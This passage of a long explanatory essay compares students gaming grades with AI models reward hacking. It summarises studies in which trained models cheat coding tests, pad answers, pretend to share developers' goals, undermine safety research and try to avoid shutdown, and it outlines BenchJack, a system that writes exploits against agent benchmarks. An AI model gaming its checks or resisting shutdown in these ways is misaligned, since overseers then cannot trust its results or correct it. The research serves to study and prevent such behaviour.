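A language model also decided whether a plan matched a patch. Liu and colleagues checked these decisions against human readers twice. The model agreed with the readers on 93 of 100 pairs in the first check, and in the second on 78% of the pairs on which two readers had agreed with each other. With 78% agreement, the model's errors could account for a difference of a few points between methods.

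Long plans have an advantage too. One plan for the airline case matched nine of the ten patches by combining several tricks, including getting off early, carrying only hand luggage and comparing fuel surcharges. The measure credits everything in a plan and doesn't penalize padding, much like the recall measure that led Wang and colleagues' models to list far too many criticisms.

Some plans matched no known patch, so they could be new loopholes. Reinforcement learning produced the largest share of these, 13% on the real regulations and about a third on the other sets. After having people look at the ones from the real regulations, the researchers concluded that most were ordinary compliant behaviour that happened to earn points.

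A plan might also score well by exploiting quirks of the simulator, Gemini-3-flash, instead of loopholes in the rules. To test for this, the researchers showed the trained model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. The model couldn't reliably tell, so they concluded that it was exploiting the rules and not the simulator. That inference is weaker for a model in training than for a student. A student has to know a teacher's tastes to play to them, but training can reinforce plans that the simulator scores highly even if the model can't predict the scores. Human readers' checks of the simulator are more reassuring, since they accepted about 90% of its translations from plans into actions.

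Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not a measure of real-world damage, which seems right. They show most clearly that a language model can list many of the loopholes in a set of rules when someone asks it for a high score. Producing sixty plans takes very little work, whereas a student gets one transcript, and the Sarasota senior needed most of a year to carry out a single plan.

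### Who gains from a loophole

Ability seems to have opposite effects on students and models. In Bar and Zussman's model of course choice, the most able students have the least to gain from lenient courses. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked 8% of the time after training, while versions with 7 billion and 14 billion did so 48% and 65% of the time.

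One reason may be that it takes no skill to enrol in film appreciation but a fair amount to write code that fools a test. For students, ability raises the grade they would get in the strict course and leaves the easy option as easy as before, so the gain from switching shrinks. For models, ability improves both the honest solution and the exploit. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

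| Model | Passes honestly | Passes by exploiting | Gain from exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Middling | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Strong | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

On these numbers, hacking would rise with ability and then fall once models could do the work properly. The experiments so far could hardly have detected the fall. Beigi and colleagues' model never passed more than about half of the complete tests, so it always had plenty to gain from hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues often made honest success impossible for a model of any ability, by setting a sales quota that nobody could meet or a test that expected a wrong answer.

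The evidence on students is limited. Cornell's SAT data are consistent with the idea but can't prove it. The Georgia records fit it a little better, since the students with the weakest predicted grades withdrew from more courses.

The firmest finding about models is that further training on rewards goes with more gaming, which held in all four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. The evidence that larger models game more is weaker. It comes mainly from one family of models and one set of deliberately flawed tests, and SocioHack doesn't support it. There, models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters found almost the same share of loopholes, and a 26-billion-parameter model from another family found fewer. Claude Opus 4 was one of the most capable models of its time and among the least likely to game its tasks, so a developer's other training choices can apparently outweigh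 any effect of ability.

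## Whether gaming one score spreads to other conduct

The experiments so far measured how often models gamed the task they were given. Developers also worry that a model trained to game one score will start to misbehave in conversations unrelated to scores, much as a parent might worry that a child who pads a transcript will start to misbehave outside school.

### A thousand harmless hacks

In 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues tested whether gaming one score spreads to other conduct in language models, using a dataset called School of Reward Hacks. It contains 1,073 short conversations covering 35 kinds of low-stakes task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. In each one, the user explains how they will judge the answer, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reproduces one in which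 the user wants a glossary of financial terms and will judge it by the number of terms. In a way very close to credit-padding, the assistant defines nearly everything twice, such as "Asset" and then "Financial Asset", or "Liability" and then "Debt Obligation".

GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and the researchers filtered out any that were harmful or dishonest. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1, a smaller version of it and two Qwen3 models to imitate the remaining conversations, so the models didn't have to discover any hacks themselves.

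The trained models gamed scoring rules they had never seen and preferred graders who were likely to miss poor work. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to scoring. It sometimes gave harmful advice, expressed a wish for power over people, or tried to avoid being shut down. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally. Jan Betley and colleagues had described this earlier that year in models trained to write insecure code.

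Copies trained on similar conversations without the hacks did not become misaligned, so the hacks seem to have caused the misalignment. But GPT-4.1 trained on the hacks misbehaved less often than models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice. Training on the coding hacks alone did not cause the wider misbehaviour, which appeared only after training on a variety of tasks.

It also isn't clear that the models had learned to seek high scores. On some questions, they were worse than the original model at avoiding a behaviour they were told would lose points. They may have learned to do whatever the scoring criteria mention.

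### Hacking in realistic coding training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning. They used coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that a model could pass by cheating the tests. The model first learned about possible hacks, either from hints in its prompt or from artificial documents added to its earlier training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded hacks that worked.

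As the model learned to hack, it also began to co-operate with people who had harmful aims, undermine safety research and pretend to share its developers' goals. Further safety training reduced this misbehaviour to zero in ordinary chat. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional misalignment* that up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with open models. Their models readily learned to hack but became misaligned only inconsistently. When the prompts contained hints, even the worst runs misbehaved only about 4% to 6% of the time on average, mostly on one or two of the tests.

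In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it generally had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to. The study covered one model in one artificial setting, but it suggests the effect isn't specific to Anthropic's training.

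### Telling the model that a hack is acceptable

The most surprising remedy is to tell the model during training that hacking is fine. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and it works as follows:

1. The developer suspects that a model can hack some of its training tasks.
2. The developer adds a line to the training prompts that allows or requests the hack. One of Jose and Stastny's told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour here.
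3. Training goes ahead with the same rewards, and the model usually learns to hack.
4. The developer removes the line before testing or releasing the model.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.

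Inoculation can sometimes reduce the hacking too. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on code written to pass one visible test without solving the problem. When the training prompts asked for that kind of code, the model later hacked less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained without the request. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a hacking rate close to 100% while the inoculation line was in the prompt and almost no hacking after it was removed.

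Other replications disagree about how well inoculation works. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that it reduced misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that placebo prompts reduced it less. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, and average misalignment was highest with their prompt asking the model to hack. They agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error made the result hard to interpret. The method also seems less useful when a model has to replace the bad behaviour with something better. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims rarely corrected those claims.

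### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Inoculation may also hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues retested a dataset from the original work on insecure code, in which users explicitly ask for flawed code to use in teaching. Models trained on this dataset had seemed well behaved, and GPT-4.1, when trained on it, again gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when the questions were worded like the teaching requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

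Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem with inoculation prompts. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt telling it to do so. When the same prompt appeared in later tests on other subjects, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, which is closer to what happens in reinforcement learning. In a different model, including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. These differences may partly explain why inoculation worked so well for Anthropic, although Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

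The cues that bring misbehaviour back can be hard to predict. In another of their experiments, prompts that said the opposite of the inoculation prompt could trigger it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that negating the original instruction often failed to stop misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring a behaviour back if they put the model into an internal state like the one it had been in during training, and that similar wording was a relatively poor guide.

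Riché and Warncke raise the more basic objection that if every training example begins with the same sentence, a model may tie everything it learns to that sentence, whatever it says. In one of their insecure-code experiments, an irrelevant prompt significantly reduced misalignment. When they trained on School of Reward Hacks, two inoculation prompts worked, but varying their wording across the training examples removed most of the benefit. They used fairly small models and usually one training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

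### When a hack spreads from one prompt to another

A hack can also spread in a narrower sense, when a model learns it under one prompt and uses it under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody tells it otherwise, which influences all the other characters it can play. Training under a prompt close to the default changes that persona, so the new behaviour spreads. If the prompt sets up a very different character, the behaviour is more likely to stay with that character.

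To test this, they measured how far a model's internal activity under each of 15 prompts differed from its activity under the default prompt. They then trained 120 models on four behaviours, including reward hacking and mentioning goblins. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour stayed tied to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

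When a model had first learned to mention goblins under the default prompt, flattery it later learned under other prompts spread more widely.

The theory suggests that developers can limit the spread by training the model under one prompt while penalising any change in how it responds under the default prompt. In a supervised experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it hacked about 69% of the time under both that prompt and others. With the penalty, it hacked 74% of the time under the training prompt but only 11% under the others.

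Zhao and colleagues also tried this with reinforcement learning, on coding problems where the model could pass automatically by defining its own test. They tested each version under four prompts, one telling the model not to hack. The table gives the average accuracy and the range of hacking rates across the four prompts.

| Training | Correct solutions | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
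| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| With a general penalty for changing | 40.3% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| With a penalty for changing the default persona | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The persona penalty was the only method that almost eliminated hacking and kept the improvement in accuracy. Hacking also disappeared under the prompt used in training, so the penalty can't simply have confined the hack to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it made the model less likely to try the exploit, so reinforcement learning had few instances of it to strengthen.

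The poor result for inoculation doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Zhao and colleagues counted hacks, which Anthropic's model also continued to produce. Unlike Anthropic, they didn't test whether hacking led to other kinds of misbehaviour, so their results can't show whether the persona penalty would prevent it.

### People who cheat in more than one place

People who are dishonest in one setting are more likely to be dishonest in another. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), the economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked university students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results. Higher numbers earned more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but some reported totals that were very unlikely to come from honest rolls. Students who reported higher totals were more likely to want government jobs. Among government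 nurses given the same task, those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

This is evidence of selection. The nurses' behaviour in both settings probably reflected a trait they already had, and nothing suggests that misreporting a die roll made anyone skip work. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018) likewise found that people who dodged fares on public transport tended to cheat more in laboratory tasks, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

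To show that gaming one score causes other misconduct, an experimenter would have to choose at random who gets drawn into cheating. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) came close to this, and found that people cheated more when the temptation grew gradually than when it was large from the start. Small acts of cheating can apparently lead to bigger ones, but the tasks were similar, so the study doesn't show that cheating spreads to unrelated conduct.

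Causes are easier to establish in models than in students, because researchers can train identical copies of a model on different data. If only the copies trained on hacks become misaligned, a difference that existed before training can't be the cause. Students differ from the start, so a school that finds more cheating among those who pad their transcripts can't tell whether the padding contributed to it.

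Padding and choosing easy courses are also allowed, unlike the cheating in these studies. The enrolment records from Cornell and Georgia contain courses and grades but no measure of honesty. Comparing cheating cases among Georgia residents and non-residents before and after the HOPE scholarship wouldn't settle the question either, because the need to keep a 3.0 average could push a student towards both easy courses and cheating, even if neither led to the other.

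An experiment could test separately whether lawful gaming and misreporting lead to dishonesty elsewhere. Researchers could randomly assign students to one of three versions of a paid quiz. In the first, students could earn more by choosing easy questions, which the rules allowed. In the second, they could earn more only by misreporting their scores, and in the third they could do neither. Everyone would then do a private die-rolling task with a different experimenter. If lawful gaming spreads to dishonesty, the first group should report higher rolls than the third.

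### Whether permission makes the difference

One explanation for why inoculation works is that permission changes what the model learns from a hack. A model that cheats against instructions may learn that it is an assistant that deceives people, whereas a model with permission learns only a way to pass tests. If so, a student who openly takes film appreciation for the A would not learn to break rules by doing it.

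The insecure-code experiments support this up to a point. Models trained on the same flawed code became broadly misaligned when nobody had asked for the flaws, but mostly didn't when users had requested them for teaching. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that prompts describing the bad behaviour worked, while a similarly worded placebo did not.

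But one of their most effective prompts was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which doesn't give permission for anything. They also found that training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, could cause misalignment. No rule forbids such tastes, so rule-breaking can't be what spread in that case. The padded glossary in School of Reward Hacks didn't break any stated rule either.

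The most direct test went against the permission explanation. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

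The comparison wasn't perfectly clean, because the documents had made the model somewhat misaligned before it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour. They also note that their training was small compared with what a developer might do. Still, a model whose outputs describe hacking as acceptable evidently doesn't get the same protection as one given a line allowing hacking during training.

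In Tan and colleagues' simpler explanation, the added line makes the behaviour less surprising. If the line already leads the model to act badly, training doesn't have to change its general character to produce the same answers. Someone who worked on the other inoculation project gives a similar account in a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. They first thought the method worked by making the instructions match the rewarded behaviour, but later came to think it works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training examples, so that training doesn't strengthen its tendency to hack.

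Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection when used in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. One model was an exception, because none of the prompts made it hack before training, yet they still worked when used to train it.

An experiment could compare these explanations by training copies of a model on the same hackable tasks, with a different line added for each copy. The table shows which lines each explanation predicts would reduce misalignment, compared with training with no added line.

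| Added line | Permission matters | Expecting the behaviour matters | Fixed wording matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the hack is allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says the hack is forbidden but this model does it anyway | No | Yes | Yes |
| States an irrelevant fact | No | No | Yes |
| Says the hack is allowed, in different words each time | Yes | Yes | No |

The researchers would have to choose lines for the first two rows that made the untrained model hack equally often. This could be difficult, since *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to draw out misbehaviour often failed, perhaps because the models refused. The researchers would also need to test the trained copies with various cues and with no added line, to catch any misbehaviour that had only been hidden.

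Existing results cover parts of the table. The "malicious, evil assistant" prompt resembles the second row, and its success counts against permission as the explanation. Riché and Warncke's rewording resembles the fourth row, and its failure on School of Reward Hacks suggests that the effect there depended largely on fixed wording. However, both results come from supervised training, while the strongest results for telling a model that hacking is acceptable come from reinforcement learning.

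## Changing the rule in universities and in AI training

Telling a model that a hack is acceptable doesn't reduce the hack's reward, whereas most other fixes try to make gaming less rewarding. Universities can lower the grades in lenient courses, rank students by a formula that adjusts for lenient grading, or stop ranking them. AI developers can limit how far training goes, combine several judges, or close loopholes before training starts.

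### Wellesley's cap on average grades

In autumn 2004 Wellesley College began asking instructors to keep the average grade at or below 3.33, a B+, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Eight departments and programmes, including economics, mathematics and chemistry, already graded below that level. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares the departments that had to change with those eight.

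Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the other departments. Before the cap, about 29% of their grades were straight A's, and the cap cut a student's chance of getting one by 14 percentage points. Enrolment in the capped courses then fell by about 19% relative to the other departments, and the number of students majoring in the affected departments by about 30%. Enrolment in advanced courses, which the cap didn't cover, hardly changed at first, so a general loss of interest in those subjects probably doesn't explain the drop.

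High grades had evidently helped attract students. Critics of grade inflation had hoped these students would move to the sciences, but few did. Students mostly switched between social sciences, and economics grew while the others shrank. After the cap, the affected departments still gave higher grades than the sciences.

The change lowered instructors' ratings. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by 5 percentage points, from 61%, and the share who advised against the professor rose from about 5% to just over 7%. An instructor who grades strictly without a common rule can expect lower ratings too, which helps explain why few do it.

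The cap also affected some students much more than others. Grades in the affected departments fell by 0.36 points for Black students and 0.33 for students with the lowest scores on a quantitative reasoning test. Butcher and colleagues think this may be because generous grading had hidden existing differences. The cap had no measurable effect on who graduated with the highest honours, which required a 3.9 average. Those students were getting nearly straight A's in every department, so a limit on average grades did little to change who ranked highest.

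### Harvard's limit on A's

Harvard College has chosen to limit A's instead of averages. According to Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education, A's made up 24% of grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20% of its undergraduates plus four more students, starting in autumn 2027 (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). Instructors can still give as many A−'s as they like.

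| Undergraduates in the course | Most A's allowed | Share of the course |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

In *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading expected the plan to reduce A's to about 34% of all grades. About 60% of courses already met the limit.

The subcommittee gave two main reasons. The first was that grades no longer distinguished between students. So many averages were close to 4.0 that eligibility for the highest honours depended on the fifth decimal place. The second was that no instructor could fix this alone, because students would leave a strict course for a lenient one. Subcommittee member Alisha Holland told colleagues that informal appeals to grade harder tended to have small, temporary and uneven effects, according to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences'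 *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (2026).

The subcommittee thought Wellesley's rule gave instructors a bad incentive, since they could make room for more A's by giving other students lower grades. This is possible in principle, but Butcher and colleagues found no increase in grades of C− or below. The subcommittee also rejected Cornell's approach of publishing medians, which had led more students to take lenient courses. At Harvard, 73% of enrolments were in courses with a median of A, so employers would have learned little from a published median, while students could have used it to find the easiest courses.

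### Objections to the cap

In a student government survey, 85% of respondents rejected the cap, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. Richard Thomas, a classics professor who opposed it, warned of "cut-throat competition" in classes of 20 or fewer, where he thinks students should learn together. Harvard Magazine's *A Cap on A's at Harvard?* describes a public meeting where professors objected that a student's grade could depend on who else enrolled, and some students expected the cap to discourage people from taking the hardest courses.

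*Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, makes the same point about Mathematics 55, a famously difficult course that only very well-prepared students take. Suppose 28 students deserve an A in physics and can choose between two versions of a course, each with 50 places and at most 14 A's. If all 28 choose the harder version, half of them won't get an A, while weaker students get the A's in the easier one.

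The subcommittee had anticipated this problem and originally proposed letting one course transfer some of its A's to another. The later motion, in *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026) by Harvard's Undergraduate Educational Policy Committee, doesn't include that provision.

The extra four A's give small courses some protection. *Response to "An Improved Grade Cap Amendment"* (Holland, 2026) defends them against the physicist Matthew Schwartz's argument that the formula wouldn't solve the problem. Holland wrote that a ten-student advanced seminar, unlike a 200-student introductory course, is not a fair sample of the university. Holland considered adjusting the cap for course level or students' earlier performance, but decided that employers would not understand such formulas. "20 percent plus four" can be stated in one sentence, but it allows as many A's in a small,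 easy course as in a seminar of the same size full of exceptional students.

### Average percentile rank

In a separate vote, by 498 to 157, Harvard's faculty also stopped using GPA to decide internal honours and prizes. From autumn 2027 the college will use average percentile rank, which won't appear on transcripts. In a course with n students, a student's percentile rank is

(r − 1) / (n − 1),

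where r is the student's position counting up from the lowest grade. Students with the same grade share the average of their positions. The registrar then averages the results over all the student's letter-graded courses.

Under the new measure, an easy A can hurt a student instead of helping. For example, imagine a student who has completed ten equally weighted courses with a GPA of 3.80 and an average percentile of 80. If we ignore the cap and everyone in film appreciation gets an A, they all tie and each has a percentile of 50. In strictly graded chemistry, the student would get a B but finish ahead of 85% of the class.

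| Eleventh course | Grade | Percentile | New GPA | New average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film appreciation | A | 50 | 3.82 | 77.3 |
| Chemistry | B | 85 | 3.73 | 80.5 |

Students gain more from taking film appreciation under GPA, but more from taking chemistry under percentile rank. If the registrar has only letter grades, though, some students still benefit from lenient grading under percentile rank. The next table compares two courses with 100 students each. The strict course gives 20 A's, the lenient one gives 70, and everyone else gets an A−.

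| Position from the bottom in either course | Strict course | Lenient course |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | A, percentile 90 | A, percentile 65 |
| 60th | A−, percentile 40 | A, percentile 65 |
| 15th | A−, percentile 40 | A−, percentile 15 |

The best student does better in the strict course, where an A is rarer, but the student in 60th place gains 25 points by choosing the lenient one. That gain disappears if instructors also submit their numerical scores, because the student would be at about the 60th percentile in either course. Harvard will encourage instructors to send scores but won't require it. The cap also helps, by preventing instructors from awarding 70 A's in a 100-student course.

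The subcommittee calculated both GPA and percentile for the class of 2025 and found a rank correlation of about 94%, so most students would have kept roughly the same place. But those students had chosen their courses while GPA still counted, so the correlation may be lower once students choose courses for their percentile.

### Seeking weaker classmates

Under the new measure, a student ranks best by taking courses with weak classmates. A student who is good at math might beat 85% of an introductory class but only half of an advanced one. The introductory course would then earn the student 35 more percentile points, even if both instructors grade equally strictly. The four extra A's allowed under the cap partly offset its effect on selective seminars, but the percentile formula has no such adjustment.

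Small courses are also risky under the percentile rank, because one place in a class of ten is worth 11 percentile points, compared with 1 point in a class of 100. If six of the ten get A's and the other four get A−'s, an A− gives a percentile of 17. The subcommittee expects this risk to offset the appeal of small courses under the cap. That may work for the average student, but one who is confident of finishing first in a small, undemanding seminar would benefit from both the cap and the percentile rank.

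Instructors can opt out of the cap by grading their courses as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and these courses don't count towards percentile rank. The subcommittee refused to let instructors who opt out keep giving letter grades without a cap. It feared that students would concentrate on a few capped courses, or even one, to get a very high rank, and fill the rest of their schedule with a "moat" of easy A's. Students could still protect their rank by taking more satisfactory/unsatisfactory courses, but the subcommittee thought few would want a transcript full of them.

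The revised motion opened another small loophole by including pass/fail students when calculating the 20%. If five friends took a large course pass/fail, the instructor could award one more A. The policy committee found in its modelling that including pass/fail students had a minimal effect on the cap, but it couldn't have modelled students who enrolled to increase the number of As.

Helping a classmate can now also put a student at a disadvantage. *Fewer A’s Shouldn’t Mean Fewer Friends* (Yu, 2026) describes fears that pre-med students will deliberately give each other wrong answers. Yu, a chemistry student, replies that students will still need each other because many problem sets are too hard to do alone.

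A course's design can reduce the conflict between helping classmates and protecting one's own grade. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) plans to use written exams with fixed standards to decide who gets a grade in the A range, and very difficult multiple-choice exams to decide which of those students get an A. Students can then study for the written exams together without hurting their own grades. Helping a friend into the A range could still lower a student's percentile rank, which depends on everybody's grades.

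### Difficulty estimated from other grades

Valen Johnson, who later ran Duke's grade look-up website, proposed a ranking that accounts for how strong a student's classmates are. His achievement index uses all students' transcripts at once to estimate how well each student performs and how strict each course's grade boundaries are.

Suppose the average grade is 3.3 in both advanced mathematics and introductory psychology. Percentile rank gives a student in the middle of either class the same score. But if the mathematics students average 3.8 in their other courses and the psychology students average 3.2, the mathematics course was probably much harder to do well in. Johnson's index would give more credit for an average grade in mathematics than for the same grade in psychology, so a student would gain little by choosing courses with weaker classmates.

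A faculty council at Duke voted the proposal down in 1997, so no one knows how students would have responded. The index is harder to explain than GPA, and grades that other people earn in courses a student never took can change that student's standing. Holland's argument for simple formulas also counts against the index, though less strongly for an internal ranking that employers never see. Estimating course difficulty also requires students to take overlapping sets of courses. If mathematics and art students never shared a course, no one could tell from their grades which group was stronger.

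### Schools that dropped class rank

Some school districts are dropping class rank instead of looking for a better ranking. Winchester, Virginia, whose superintendent complained of students' "dumb decisions", replaced it with three levels of honours, according to Education Week. California Area, a Pennsylvania district of 900 students, is phasing in a similar system. Its superintendent said students competing for the top ten were crying over a single B on a test.

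Any number of students can reach an honours level, so students no longer need to overtake a particular classmate. Like the cutoffs that Millard planned in Nebraska, honours levels matter most to students close to a boundary. If the district still calculates weighted GPA the same way, an art course can still pull a student below that boundary. The superintendents explained why the districts changed, but they gave no figures on whether students then chose different courses.

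The school district in Watertown, Connecticut, kept its weighted GPA but changed the weights. Its technology specialist had found that the formula gave students a bigger advantage for hard mathematics and science courses than for hard humanities courses. The district weighted the two equally and made advanced courses easier to enter. Equal weights remove a reason to avoid advanced history, but the formula still penalizes students for taking an unweighted course such as art.

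### Harvard before the cap takes effect

Harvard students were reporting heavier workloads before the faculty voted. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analysed about 130,000 course evaluations from autumn 2023 to spring 2026. In courses offered in both autumn 2023 and autumn 2025, students reported about 20% more work outside class in the later term. The reported workload rose 56% in History of Art and Architecture courses and 51% in General Education courses, but barely changed in mathematics, statistics and computer science, which were already among the heaviest subjects.

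A course called "Sleep", previously known as easy, went from about two hours of work a week to nearly four. Across the college, courses with under four hours of weekly work made up 29% of evaluations in autumn 2023 and 6% two years later. Students estimated the hours themselves, but the figures suggest that light courses have become much harder to find.

The cap can't have caused this, because it won't begin until autumn 2027 and most of the increase came in autumn 2024, when the subcommittee had barely started work. In its proposal, the subcommittee considers whether students will start looking for light workloads instead of high grades, and answers, "Perhaps, but even that is progress." If courses with little work disappear for other reasons, researchers might later wrongly credit the cap with preventing that shift.

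A's had also fallen to 53% in autumn 2025, several months before the vote, according to a Crimson report cited by The Washington Times (2026). Either informal pressure works better than Holland suggested, or the drop is one of the temporary ones she described.

The college's dean of undergraduate education has urged instructors to follow the cap from autumn 2026, a year early, and some are already replacing personal judgement with checklists. Last year, 91% of undergraduates in theatre, dance and media courses received an A. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026) describes how Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre, has added weekly writing assignments and marks for attendance and punctuality. The cap was meant to make an A a better sign of distinction, but these changes may make punctuality count for more. Simpson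 worries that students will focus on meeting each requirement and take fewer creative risks, and he doesn't yet know how to grade a gifted performer who misses the measurable ones.

Harvard will review the policy after three years. Researchers could use the 60% of courses that already met the limit as a comparison group, much as Butcher and colleagues did at Wellesley, although early adoption will make the policy's starting date less clear.

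### Limiting how far a model drifts

Universities change a grading rule and wait for students to respond. AI developers can also restrict the response directly. The most common way is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model in training moves away from the model it started as:

adjusted reward = r − β log(π / π₀).

Here r is the original reward, π is the trained model's probability of giving that answer, and π₀ is the starting model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to measure how far training had gone.

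Suppose the starting model pads 1% of its answers, and padding earns 1 extra point. The policy with the highest adjusted reward multiplies the odds of padding by e^(1/β). If β is 0.5, padding rises to only about 7% of answers. If β is 0.1, it rises to over 99%. A stronger penalty (a larger β) therefore limits padding, even though padding still earns the extra point.

The same calculation applies to a rare but excellent answer, so the penalty also holds back real improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained their coding model with a general penalty on changes, hacking disappeared, but so did most of the improvement in accuracy. Their narrower penalty on changes to the default persona kept the improvement. A school could impose a similar general restriction by making most courses compulsory, but that would also stop students from taking useful courses outside the usual programme.

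### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the proxy and the goal diverge too much. They save copies of the model during training, test each one with a better measure that doesn't affect the reward, and keep the best copy. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a developer who used the complete tests to decide when to stop would have kept the copy from around step 100, even though the reward was still rising.

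In their experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It made training settle sooner but didn't improve quality at a given distance from the starting model.

Stopping early works only if the better measure is reliable. If the developer can afford to run that measure on every attempt, they might as well use it as the reward. Human judgement is usually too expensive for that, so a developer who relies on it can check only occasionally and may miss the point where the model performs best. Stopping early also gives up whatever the model might have learned later. And if a model starts hacking in its first few training steps, there may be no good copy to keep.

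### Combining several reward models

A single reward model may have a weakness that others don't share, so developers can train several and combine their scores. Suppose three models score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Padded | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 |

Averaging the scores ranks the padded answer higher, because two of the models give longer answers higher scores. Using the lowest score instead puts the sound answer ahead, just as taking the minimum kept empty steps from raising a solution's score. Another option is to subtract a penalty when the models disagree.

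In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested these methods in experiments modelled on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, either method reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it.

Combining reward models' scores doesn't help when every model makes the same mistake. If the third model had also rewarded length and scored the padded answer 0.8, that answer would have won under either rule. Asking three teachers to grade an essay has the same problem if all three prefer long essays. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models tended to share errors. Groups did better when their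 members were trained separately from the beginning than when they started from the same language model.

### Looking for loopholes before training

Automatic tests have loopholes that a developer can look for in advance. In May 2026 Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, described BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to attack tests of other AI agents. It works in three stages:

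1. It maps how the test runs and where the scoring program handles material that the tested agent can change.
2. It searches for eight kinds of flaw, such as leaving the answers where the agent can read them.
3. It writes an exploit that tries to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks, then runs it to check that it works.

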